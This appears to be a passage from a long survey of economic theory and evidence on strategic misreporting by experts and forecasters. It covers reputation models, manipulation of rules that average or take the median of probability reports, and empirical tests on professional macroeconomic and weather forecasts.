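An expert may also want people to think well of her motives. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants the same decisions as the government but knows it suspects her of an agenda. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

Suppose some hydrologists secretly work for construction firms and always want the government to expect a flood. The others are honest, and their evidence is right 80% of the time. The government consults the same hydrologist about two separate possible floods, and initially puts the chance of each at 50%. In the second round she has no future reputation to protect, so an honest hydrologist tells the truth and a biased one warns of a flood. If the government considers her equally likely to be either, her warning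 raises its probability of a flood to 60%. If it is 90% sure that she is honest, the warning raises it to about 75%. An honest hydrologist therefore wants to enter the second round with a good reputation so that the government will listen to her.

Since biased hydrologists warn more often, any warning makes the government more suspicious of the hydrologist who gives it, even if the flood then comes. An honest hydrologist who sees signs of a flood in the first round may therefore say that none is coming, to protect her influence over the next decision. If the second decision matters enough to her, she will say this whatever she sees, so the first round conveys nothing. She also fails to distinguish herself from the biased hydrologists, since they no longer gain anything by behaving differently from her.

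The direction of the shading depends on whom the audience distrusts. If the audience suspected hydrologists of working for developers who wanted to build on the flood plain, an honest hydrologist would be tempted to overstate the danger. But Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that concern for reputation can sometimes push even an unbiased expert towards the suspect position.

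In Morris's model, the fear of exposure also makes biased advisers less biased, and the government learns something about whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from the honest adviser's silence depends on the model's parameters, so Morris doesn't conclude that governments should ignore reputations.

### Eminent experts and safe advice

In the rainfall example, the audience sees the outcome whatever the forecaster says, but sometimes the advice determines whether anyone finds out if the adviser was right. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a risky option, such as a new treatment, or a safe one. If the client takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it succeeds. If the client takes the safe option, no one learns anything about the expert's ability, so her reputation doesn't change.

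An adviser who cares about her reputation recommends the risky option if its probability of success is at least L/(G + L), where G is how much a success would raise her reputation and L is how much a failure would lower it. A junior doctor who would gain 3 points from a success and lose 1 from a failure recommends a new treatment if its probability of success is at least 25%. An eminent doctor who would gain 1 and lose 3 recommends it only if the probability is at least 75%. A bonus for success worth 2 points would lower the eminent doctor's threshold to 50%.

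Eminent experts recommend risky options less often if, as reputation rises, failure does more damage relative to the benefit of success. Lukyanov and Vlasova call this condition relative diagnosticity. It is plausible for someone with little left to prove, but not guaranteed. If success helped eminent experts more than juniors, the eminent ones could take more risks. Clients are also more likely to follow an eminent expert's advice, but this doesn't change her threshold for recommending a risky option, because it makes the gain and the loss more likely in the same proportion.

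The option that protects an expert's reputation isn't always the timid one. A river gauge records a flood whether or not the town has a barrier, so an adviser's mistakes will show whether or not she recommends building one. But if a government closes a laboratory to prevent the accidental release of a virus, nobody learns whether one would have happened. An eminent adviser could therefore protect her reputation by recommending closure, and she would have to overstate the risk if her honest estimate didn't justify it.

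The adviser might also say nothing. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026), an engineer must certify a project before a client can carry it out, and her future income depends on her reputation. A failure is weak evidence against her if the client was careless, but strong evidence if the client worked hard. Suppose 90% of the projects good engineers approve are sound, compared with 60% for poor engineers, and unsound projects always fail. The audience thinks she is equally likely to be good or poor. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers the probability that she is good from 50% to 44%. If the effort gives it a 90% chance, a failure lowers that probability to 29%. Making effort easier for clients can therefore lead an engineer who dislikes risk to her income to permanently stop certifying projects. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove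 that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

### A listener who has to choose

All of these audiences only form an opinion of the expert, but in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the listener must choose between two speakers. One is an expert who knows the truth, the other is a quack who knows nothing, and both want only to be chosen. The main application is a person comparing answers from two AI chatbots, though the model fits rival witnesses in court just as well.

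The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener knows it roughly, say to within 0.3, and rejects any claim outside that range. If only one of the two claims is plausible, she knows who the expert is. If both are, she can't tell, and tossing a coin seems fair.

The coin toss would lead quacks to make moderate claims, because a quack who says 0 has a 30% chance of sounding plausible, while one who says 1 has only a 15% chance. The listener can prevent this by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims. In the equilibrium, she selects a quack 45% of the time if he plausibly says 0, and 90% of the time if he plausibly says 1. Either claim then gives him a 13.5% chance of being selected, so he has no reason to prefer moderate ones. The expert does best by telling the truth, which is always plausible. The listener loses nothing by favouring extreme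 claims, because she was indifferent between the two speakers.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's audience has no choice to make that could offset the expert's temptation to moderate. Hörner and Onuchic find that the expert can still tell the truth when they relax several assumptions, including that the expert knows the exact truth. But truth-telling is only the best of several equilibria, and it relies on there being one speaker who is better informed than the other. The listener also needs some knowledge of her own to test the claims, and that knowledge is hard to get for an unprecedented catastrophe.

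The models predict opposite kinds of misreporting depending on what the expert is rewarded for and what her audience expects:

| Condition | Prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Audience takes forecasts as honest, and the expert has no private knowledge of her ability | Moderation | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| The same expert, but the audience allows for her incentives | Vagueness, or no information if the event is rare enough | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
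| Audience takes forecasts as honest best estimates, and the expert privately knows her ability | Exaggeration | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| Only the most accurate forecaster wins | Exaggeration of private evidence | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| Audience suspects some advisers of an agenda | Shading away from the suspected side, or no information | Morris |
| Safe advice reveals nothing, and failure hurts eminent experts relatively more | Safer recommendations from eminent experts | Lukyanov and Vlasova |
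| Listener selects one of two speakers and favours the more extreme plausible claim | Honesty from the expert | Hörner and Onuchic |

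## How does the way reports are combined decide which way experts shade them?

A government worried about floods often consults several advisers and combines their figures into one. This gives each adviser another reason to shade her report, even if she has no bias and doesn't care about her reputation. If she trusts her own estimate more than her colleagues', she wants the combined figure to be close to hers.

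Suppose five advisers put the probability of a flood at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. They all agree with the government that a barrier is worth building if the probability is at least 10%, so the last two want one and the other three don't. An adviser who thought her colleagues knew as much as she did might accept their average, but these five have heard each other's arguments and still disagree.

### The plain average

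If everyone is honest, the average is 7.6% and the government doesn't build. The adviser who believes 20% can raise the average to 10% by saying 32%. The adviser who believes 1% can then lower it to 9.8% by saying 0, and the first adviser can respond by saying 33%. If all three sceptics say 0, she has to say 40% to keep the average at 10%, and they can't respond because they can't go below 0.

The sceptics can barely lower the average because their honest figures are already close to zero. If they all said 0, the average would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, while the two worried advisers could raise it by 34 points if both said 100%. A single adviser can get the barrier by saying 50%, even if the other four all say 0. With a threshold of 10%, one adviser can secure the barrier alone on any panel of up to ten people.

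If the height of the barrier depends on the average report, each adviser has a reason to keep moving the average towards her own credence. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) analyses this kind of decision, with advisers who share the same values, know each other's credences, and each want the choice that is best by their own credence. An adviser who finds the average too high lowers her report, and one who finds it too low raises hers, until each gets the average she wants or reaches 0 or 100%. In the flood example, the most worried adviser ends up saying 100% and the other four say 0. The average is then 20%, which is her own credence and more than twice the honest average.

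With n advisers, the equilibrium average is the median of their credences and the n − 1 figures 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. For five advisers these extra figures are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the middle number of

1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 20, 40, 60, 80

is 20. If nobody on a panel of five believes more than 20%, the equilibrium average is always the highest credence. A government that saw only the reports would think its advisers were hopelessly divided, since four of them call a flood impossible and one calls it certain.

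This contest can leave every adviser worse off. Chambers and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which could be no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. One adviser gives 50% each to no flood and a minor flood, and the other gives 50% each to a minor and a major flood. If both report honestly, the average is 25%, 50% and 25%. But each adviser gains by moving weight from the minor flood, which her colleague already supports, to the outcome that only she considers possible. When both do this, the average becomes one third for each outcome, which both like less than the honest average.

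### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

Figure skating competitions drop the highest and lowest scores so that one judge can't distort the result. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that this doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Several advisers on the same side can exaggerate together, and the rule removes only one of their reports.

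If the government averages the middle three reports, honest advisers produce 5.7%. In equilibrium, the three sceptics say 0, the most worried adviser says 100%, and the adviser who believes 10% says 30%. The middle three reports are then 0, 0 and 30%, which average 10%. (Louis and colleagues require that no group can gain by changing its reports together. Otherwise almost anything is an equilibrium, because if all five say the same number, nobody can change the result alone.)

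In an experiment testing the theory, 135 students at the University of Cyprus, in groups of five, each voted for a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's number and that target. The students knew each other's targets and could watch the votes change until time ran out. The group's number was the plain average of the votes for a third of the students, the average of the middle three votes for another third, and the median for the rest.

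Students' votes were on average 20.3 points from their own targets under the plain average, 19.5 under the trimmed average and 12.5 under the median. Dropping the extreme votes therefore barely reduced misreporting. Under both averages, the group's number was closer to the equilibrium than to the result of honest votes. Under the median, students with the middle target voted only 2.8 points away from it, but those with the most extreme targets were still 18.6 points away, perhaps because their votes had little effect on the result.

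Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, also found that people cast extreme votes under the average when the best strategy was easy to identify. Results under a version of the median were mixed. Participants in these experiments had a known target and an incentive to reach it. Real advisers may not know what their colleagues will say, and some may be reluctant to state a probability they don't believe.

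### Averaging log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Some forecasters use logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the experts' odds and converts the result back into a probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that this method can be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence, and that it has performed very well on real-world data.

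Logarithmic pooling is attractive because it responds to differences between small probabilities. Suppose one adviser says a dam has a 10% chance of failing, and another, who has inspected it, says 0.1%. The plain average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the inspector said 0.01%. Logarithmic pooling gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

The same sensitivity lets a sceptic pull the result down by misreporting. Honest reports from the five flood advisers give 4.7%. If the adviser who believes 1% says one in a million instead, the result falls to 0.8%, and if she says 0, it falls to 0 whatever anyone else says. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which applies pooling rules to the parts of a neural network, calls this the veto effect. Under the plain average, saying 0 would lower the result by only 0.2 percentage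 points.

The most worried adviser, who believes 20%, would have to say 93% to raise the logarithmic pool to 10%. The adviser who believes 1% could cancel that by saying 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. The two exaggerations are equally large in log-odds, but the second is much harder to detect. A claim of 93% would alarm everybody, while many decades without a flood would be consistent with an annual risk of either 1% or 0.018%.

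The sceptics lose much of this advantage if the worried advisers are willing to report absurdly high probabilities. Suppose the government accepts only reports between 0.1% and 99.9%, and each adviser wants the combined figure to match her own credence. In equilibrium, the sceptics report 0.1%, the most worried adviser reports 99.9%, and the adviser who believes 10% reports 94%. The combined figure is then 10%, about twice what honest reports would have given. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) studies manipulation of this pool using a distance based on log-ratios. On that scale the pool is an average, so an adviser can move it towards her view by overshooting, as she can with a plain average.

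### The median

The median of the five credences is 5%. If the most worried adviser says 100% instead of 20%, the median is still 5%, because she was already above it. She can move it only by saying less than 5%, which would take it further from her own view. For the same reason, the sceptics gain nothing by saying 0%.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, generalised this. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no adviser can do better than report honestly, whatever the others report. Moulin assumed that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each adviser has a favourite value for the combined figure and, of two values on the same side of that favourite, never prefers the one further away. Every strategy-proof rule that treats advisers equally is then a median of their reports and some fixed extra ballots, known as phantom voters.

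The government chooses the extra ballots in advance. Two at 0% and two at 100% cancel out and leave the ordinary median of five reports. The 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in Chambers and colleagues' formula are ballots of this kind. So when everyone manipulates the plain average, the result equals the median of the advisers' honest reports and four extra ballots at those figures. When the event is rare, all four ballots pull the result towards the more worried advisers.

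Taking the median may not make honesty optimal if an expert's preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the government would build a half-height barrier if the median were 5%. The adviser who believes 10% wants a full barrier, but thinks a half-height one is worse than none because people would build houses behind it. She therefore reports 0 instead of 10%, which lowers the median to 2% and prevents the half-height barrier.

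A strategy-proof rule also doesn't guarantee that advisers report their credences. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, define honesty as reporting the result one wants, which may differ from one's credence. Suppose the adviser who believes 5% counts the loss from a flood double, as in the original flood example, and so wants a barrier. If she says 10%, the median becomes 10% and the government builds it. The median removes her incentive to exaggerate to offset her colleagues' reports, but her bias still gives her a reason to report a higher probability than she believes.

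### Acting on the highest report

A cautious government might build whenever any adviser says 10% or more. This rule relies on the highest report, which is the median when all the extra ballots are set at 100%, so it is also strategy-proof in Moulin's sense. But an adviser who believes 7% and wants the barrier can get it by exaggerating slightly, to 10%, and the sceptics can't counter this because lowering their own reports doesn't affect the highest one.

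Consulting more people makes this worse. If each adviser independently has a 5% chance of being someone who would say 10% whatever the evidence, the chance that a panel includes at least one such person is 23% with five advisers and 64% with twenty.

The table compares the rules for the five advisers, assuming that each wants the combined figure to match her own credence.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result in equilibrium | Reports in equilibrium (%) |
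|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.6% | 20% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 |
| Average of the middle three | 5.7% | 10% | 0, 0, 0, 30, 100 |
| Average log-odds, limited to 0.1–99.9% | 4.7% | 10% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 94, 99.9 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 |
| Highest report | 20% | 20% | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 |

### Discounting alarming reports

A government that expects exaggeration may try to correct for it. If it halves the average, the most worried adviser has to say 82% to get the barrier built, instead of the 32% that would be enough without the correction. If it divides the average by three, she can't get it built alone even by saying 100%, but she can if the adviser who believes 10% exaggerates too.

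The correction does the most damage when the panel is honest. If all five advisers believed the probability was 15% and said so, halving the average would give 7.5% and the government wouldn't build the barrier, although everyone involved would have wanted it built. Advisers who expect the government to halve their average will say 30%. That gets the barrier built, but it also gives the government a reason to keep discounting their reports, as with a single adviser known to exaggerate.

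Averaging discounts each report, since each of five reports counts for only one fifth of the result. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, finds that people in a group exaggerate their preferences because the decision-maker reacts less to each of their messages than to a single adviser's. A lone adviser with a bias can convey only a rough range, and Kawamura finds that as the group grows, the most that each member can credibly convey shrinks towards a simple yes or no.

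### What strategy-proof rules lose

Suppose the most worried adviser discovers a crack in the river embankment and honestly raises her estimate from 20% to 90%. The plain average rises from 7.6% to 21.6%. Averaging the log-odds instead raises the group's estimate from 4.7% to 9.2%. The median stays at 5%, because it depends on how many advisers are above it, not on how far above it they are. For the same reason, exaggeration doesn't move it either.

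The median works better when the advisers are about equally well informed. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe an English fair where around 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. They prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows if people's errors are independent and each person is less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low. If people tend to err in one direction, using a report ranked above or below the median can correct for it. But the government would have to know the direction, which is difficult if the event has never happened.

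A rule that experts can manipulate, such as the average, may be the better choice. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) compares the average with the median when strategic committee members each hold some private information. If that information is uniformly distributed, the average gives better decisions than the median for a group of any size, as long as the organiser sets the right limits on what members can report.

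Limits help because they restrict exaggeration while still letting the size of reports count. If the government refused any report above 25%, the five flood advisers' contest over the plain average would end at 10% instead of 20%. But the government would not learn how serious the crack in the embankment was, because an adviser who believed 90% could report only 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists handling experts who want to influence the combined forecast as an open problem in robust aggregation, the study of how to combine forecasts well without knowing exactly how the experts' information is related.

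### Several figures at once

A government may need to know how high the water will rise, not just whether there will be a flood. Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's result to this case. Each adviser states her probability that the water will stay below each possible level. The government then takes the median at each level, adding extra ballots if it wants.

Suppose the five advisers put the probability of water above three metres at 5%, 8%, 15%, 20% and 40%, and above four metres at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The group's probabilities are the medians, 15% and 5%, so it gives a 10% chance to a peak between three and four metres. No adviser can bring the group's probability at any level closer to her own by misreporting, even if nobody yet knows which level will matter for the decision. Honesty is therefore best for advisers who want the group's whole curve of probabilities to be as close as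 possible to theirs.

This method can still exclude minority views. If two advisers are certain that the water will peak at three metres and a third is certain it will peak at five, the median gives five metres no chance. Laraki and Varloot propose an alternative that would give it a one-third chance, in proportion to the number of advisers who expect it. With five advisers of equal weight, this amounts to adding ballots at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at every level. The group's probability of water above four metres would then be 20%, the same as the most worried adviser's figure.

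Medians cause more trouble when one figure depends on two others. Suppose a flood requires both a storm surge and a failure of the sea wall, and three advisers give these probabilities:

| Adviser | Surge | Wall fails in a surge | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 8% |

Each adviser's figures are consistent, but the medians aren't, because 40% of 40% is 16%, not the third median. With a threshold of 10%, the government would build if it multiplied the first two medians but not if it used the third.

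If the government multiplies the first two, adviser A can manipulate the result by saying that the wall has only a 20% chance of failing. The median for the wall then falls to 20% and the flood estimate to 8%, which is her own estimate of the chance of a flood. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule avoids this kind of problem if it must accept any consistent reports, give consistent answers, treat advisers equally, and favour neither side when the group splits between two views. The government could ask only for the probability of a flood and take the median, but then it wouldn't learn whether its advisers were worried about the weather or the wall.

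## Do professional forecasters publish what they believe?

Only the forecaster knows what she believes, so comparing forecasts with outcomes can't by itself distinguish deliberate misreporting from honest error. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that an honest and competent forecaster wouldn't produce, and checked whether those patterns fit the forecasters' incentives.

Most of the tests use forecast errors. Suppose an economist predicts 2% inflation in January and raises her forecast to 3% in April, and inflation turns out to be 2.7%. One such miss means little, but if outcomes regularly land between her old forecast and her new one, she would do better to revise less, and she can see the pattern in her own record. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasters typically revise too much, although the average of their forecasts moves too little. Both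 can happen when forecasters receive different pieces of news. Each overreacts to her own piece, but the average still moves less than it would if everyone had all the pieces.

A forecaster who fails this test has either misreported or misjudged, and the test can't show which. Passing it doesn't prove honesty either. In the model by Marinovic and colleagues, concern for reputation moves forecasts towards the consensus, competing in a contest moves them away from it, and the two effects can cancel out exactly. Researchers therefore also check whether the bias differs between forecasters with different incentives, and whether it disappears among those with no incentive to misreport.

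### Following the employer's incentives

An early test went against the strategic explanation. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) reasoned that poorly informed forecasters would imitate the way good forecasters revise their forecasts. In forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills, they found the opposite bias, towards the habits of inaccurate forecasters. They concluded that honest mistakes explained this bias better than their models of imitation did.

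Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) considered a different motive, publicity. A consultancy gains publicity if its economist alone predicts a recession that then happens, while a bank that uses forecasts internally mainly wants them to be accurate. Laster and his colleagues found that, over twenty years of US output forecasts, forecasters strayed further from the consensus in industries where publicity mattered more. Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic bias and professional affiliations of macroeconomic forecasters*, tested this explanation against two others, that forecasters predict what their employers want and that they use extreme forecasts to signal confidence. A 26-year panel of annual GDP forecasts fitted the publicity explanation.

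Career concerns also seem to affect forecasts. Lamont (2002) found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. Hong and Kubik (2003) found that stock analysts who forecast companies' profits accurately were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, but so were optimistic analysts, even after allowing for accuracy. If an analyst's firm had helped the company sell its shares, accuracy mattered less to her career and optimism mattered more.

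These studies show that the incentives exist and that forecasts differ in the expected direction, but honest forecasters could also differ in this way because of the jobs they choose. An economist with unusual opinions may prefer to work for a consultancy that seeks publicity, and an analyst who is sincerely enthusiastic about shares may suit a brokerage that sells them.

### Standing out from the crowd

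Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, designed a sharper test, which depends on where a forecaster's information comes from. They suppose that she wants her forecast to be close to the outcome but far from everyone else's, so she minimises the expected value of

(f − x)² − λ(f − c)²

where f is her forecast, x is the outcome, c is the average forecast, and λ measures how much she wants to stand out. If λ is zero, she reports what she believes. If λ is one half, she overstates her distance from the others by as much as that distance itself. A forecaster who believes inflation will be 3%, and expects the average forecast to be 2.8%, then reports 3.2%.

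Her private evidence helps her stand out because nobody else has it, whereas public news moves everybody's forecast. She therefore gives too much weight to her private evidence and too little to public news. The table shows the effect for a large group of forecasters with λ at one half, assuming that private evidence, public news and earlier expectations are equally reliable, each with an error variance of 1.

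| | Honest forecast | Forecast that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on private evidence | 33% | 50% |
| Weight on public news | 33% | 25% |
| Weight on earlier expectations | 33% | 25% |
| Expected squared error of one forecaster | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Expected squared error of the average | 0.22 | 0.13 |

When forecasters shade their forecasts toward their private evidence, each forecast becomes less accurate, but the average becomes more accurate. Errors in private evidence cancel out across the group, while an error in public news affects every forecast. So a government that averages many forecasts might benefit from the shading, though one that relies on a single forecaster would get a less accurate forecast.

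In the 2023 version of their paper, Gemmi and Valchev applied the test to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 participants each quarter. They used 15 series, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and kept only forecasters who had taken part at least ten times. Their main results are for forecasts three quarters ahead.

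For the public news, they used the average forecast from the previous survey, which every participant could look up before answering the next one. An average of 3% is news to a forecaster who had said 2% but not to one who had said 3%, so they measured the gap between the previous average and each forecaster's own previous forecast. They then estimated how strongly each forecaster's next error depended on this gap and on how much she had revised her forecast.

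For inflation in GDP prices, the coefficient on the gap was 0.81. Suppose two forecasters both raise their forecasts by one point, but the previous average equalled the first's old forecast and was one point above the second's. The outcome minus the new forecast will then tend to be 0.81 points higher for the second forecaster, so she should have moved further towards the others. The coefficient on revisions was −0.68, so among forecasters with the same gap, those who revised upwards by an extra point tended to overshoot the outcome by an extra 0.68 points.

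The coefficient on the gap was positive for all 15 series, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93. The coefficient on revisions was negative for 13 series, and clearly different from zero for 12 of those. This pattern fits forecasters who want to stand out, but not those who shade towards the consensus to look well informed or those who simply overreact to all news.

### Forecasts with no audience

To see whether the pattern disappears without the incentive, Gemmi and Valchev turned to the Greenbook, a set of forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before meetings on interest rates. The Fed publishes it only after five years, so the staff have little to gain from standing out. It covers 11 of the same series. Some of the estimates are:

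| Series | Revision: survey | Revision: Fed staff | Gap: survey | Gap: Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.34 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GDP price inflation | −0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Consumer price inflation | −0.48 | −0.03 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Industrial production | −0.59 | −0.05 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Housing starts | −0.58 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
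| State and local government spending | −0.83 | −0.60 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

For eight of the 11 series, neither of the Fed staff's coefficients was clearly different from zero. The exceptions were the two government spending series, where the staff showed both biases, and consumer prices, where they underreacted to the survey average even more than the private forecasters did.

This is good evidence that the bias isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that incentives cause it. The Greenbook contains one forecast per quarter instead of 40, so the estimates are much less precise. They rule out an underreaction as large as the survey's for industrial production, housing starts and unemployment, but not for GDP price inflation. The Fed's forecasters also differ from private ones in ways other than incentives. They work as a team and share information, which could correct an individual's excessive faith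 in her own evidence.

Gemmi and Valchev also compared two kinds of public news. The latest official inflation figure helps predict future inflation, but the previous average forecast is a better guide to what rivals will say next. A forecaster who wants to stand out should therefore neglect the average more than the official figure, and the survey participants did so.

If the theory is right, we can infer forecasters' beliefs from their published forecasts. Gemmi and Valchev estimated λ at about 0.7 on average. They calculated that honest forecasts of real GDP would vary less than half as much between forecasters as published ones do, and that the squared error of the average forecast would be almost 50% larger. These figures assume that standing out explains the whole pattern. But their fitted model produces a coefficient on the gap of only 0.13 for real GDP, compared with 0.57 in the data,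 so something else may be contributing.

Random error is one possible explanation. Suppose every forecaster believes inflation will be 2%, but one carelessly enters 1.5% in January and 2.5% in April. She appears to have raised her forecast by a full point and overshot. The January average was also above her January figure, so in the regression, errors like hers look like overreaction to private evidence and underreaction to the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev removed extreme forecasts more aggressively and still found their main result, which addresses large errors but not necessarily many small ones.

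### Why would anyone shade an anonymous forecast?

The Philadelphia Fed publishes the survey responses without names, so participants can't gain publicity from them. But economists who sell forecasts have usually already prepared one for their clients, and sending the same figure is easier than working out a new one. According to Gemmi and Valchev, when the European Central Bank asked participants in its own anonymous survey what they submitted, more than 90% said in 2008 that they gave their latest available forecast, and 82% said so in 2013. Gemmi and Valchev also cite a suggestion by Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters may worry about the survey's editor noticing if their private and public figures differ.

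If forecasters reuse their public forecasts in an anonymous survey, any shading would carry over. Individuals also overreact, and the average responds sluggishly, in much the same way in the Blue Chip survey, which publishes names. Reuse explains how an anonymous survey could contain shaded forecasts, but someone whose public forecast was honest could also give the European Central Bank the same number they published.

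### Or do forecasters simply trust themselves too much?

An overconfident forecaster who reports exactly what she believes would also give too much weight to her private evidence. Broer and Kohlhas argue for this explanation in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, using the same survey's inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020. In their account, forecasters think their own information is better than it is and better than other people's.

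Broer and Kohlhas used the probabilities that survey participants gave for different ranges of inflation to work out how sure each forecaster was. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method of estimation. Broer and Kohlhas also compared forecasters at financial institutions with those at other large firms and found that the two groups overreacted almost equally, by 0.38 points for each point of revision. This counts against the strategic explanation if the two groups have different reasons to seek publicity, although Laster and colleagues and Ashiya found differences between industries in how extreme the forecasts were.

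Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreacted to the previous average forecast and underreacted to some other public information, such as changes in unemployment. They argue that the contest theory can't explain this mixture. But they used the level of the average, whereas Gemmi and Valchev used its distance from each forecaster's own previous figure. Gemmi and Valchev argue that the level gives misleading results because it is correlated with what the forecaster already thought. When Broer and Kohlhas used distance instead, they also found that forecasters who had been above the average tended to be too high again, so the two papers largely agree on that pattern but disagree about its cause.

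Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, add a more direct measure of public news. The survey form shows participants the latest official figures next to the boxes where they enter their forecasts. Using 14 of these series, the researchers split each forecast revision into a part that the public figures and the forecaster's earlier expectations could explain, and a remainder. Forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost all the series. Their errors would have been substantially smaller if they had replaced their own remainder with the average of everyone's.

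A model of overconfident forecasters reproduced these patterns well when the forecasters underestimated the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. But the model assumes that forecasters report honestly, so its good fit can't show that they do. Adam and colleagues say they don't explain why forecasters rely too much on private information, but they list the wish to stand out as one possible reason.

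The stated ranges don't show whether forecasters publish what they believe either, because forecasters can misreport those too. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may state a narrower range than the one she believes.

A more informative test would change forecasters' incentives without changing their beliefs. Suppose a survey organiser privately paid some forecasters for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, and kept their answers secret. If an economist who publishes 3.2% told the organiser 3%, she must have been shading her public forecast. If she said 3.2% both times, she probably believes it, as long as the payment was large enough to make her reconsider her answer. Researchers could also compare economists' forecasts with how they invest their own money, or follow economists who move from banks to consultancies, since shading should change with the employer but overconfidence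 should persist.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

The forecasters so far mostly wanted attention or a career. Others care about what people do with the forecast, as the flood adviser does.

Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched economists in a Wall Street Journal survey to their political affiliations. Republican economists predicted growth about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, relative to Democratic economists, when a Republican was president. They found no such difference for inflation, unemployment or interest rates, though an economist who wanted to help her party might well have skewed those forecasts too. They suggest that the growth gap reflects sincere political beliefs about whose policies work, which have more room to influence growth forecasts because growth is harder to predict.

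Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own policymakers look more strategic. Members of the committee that sets interest rates submit individual forecasts, but only some of them vote at any one time. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who wanted higher interest rates predicted more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted lower rates predicted less. The theory of a biased adviser predicts this, since a member without a vote can still influence the decision through her forecast. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks take turns to vote on a fixed schedule, so their opinions don't determine when they vote. But the voters also include the Fed's governors, who always vote and may differ from the regional presidents in other ways. The non-voters' forecasts may also have been sincere, since people who expect more inflation naturally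 want higher rates.

Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of rain forecasts by the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, and found that it overstated the chance of rain overall, with low probabilities among the least reliable. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time, and that the company acknowledged inflating the figure deliberately. Viewers are angrier about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. The US National Weather Service, which doesn't depend on viewers in the same way, had no comparable bias.

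### A laboratory version

Meloso and colleagues ran an experiment on reputation with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. They used imaginary balls, each with a coloured core inside a coloured shell. The core's colour was the fact to predict, and the shell's colour was the evidence. In one urn, every shell matched its core, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

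A reporter saw the shell of a ball, without knowing which urn it came from, and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate. To keep the game simple, a reporter who saw blue had to report blue, but one who saw orange could report either colour. Reporters chose their plan before seeing the shell.

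The experimenters varied how many of the ten cores were blue, but blue was always more common. When six were blue, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core, so a reporter could look well informed by telling the truth. When eight were blue, that chance was only 43%. A reporter who saw an orange shell would then usually look better by saying blue, and misreporting is the only equilibrium with eight blue cores.

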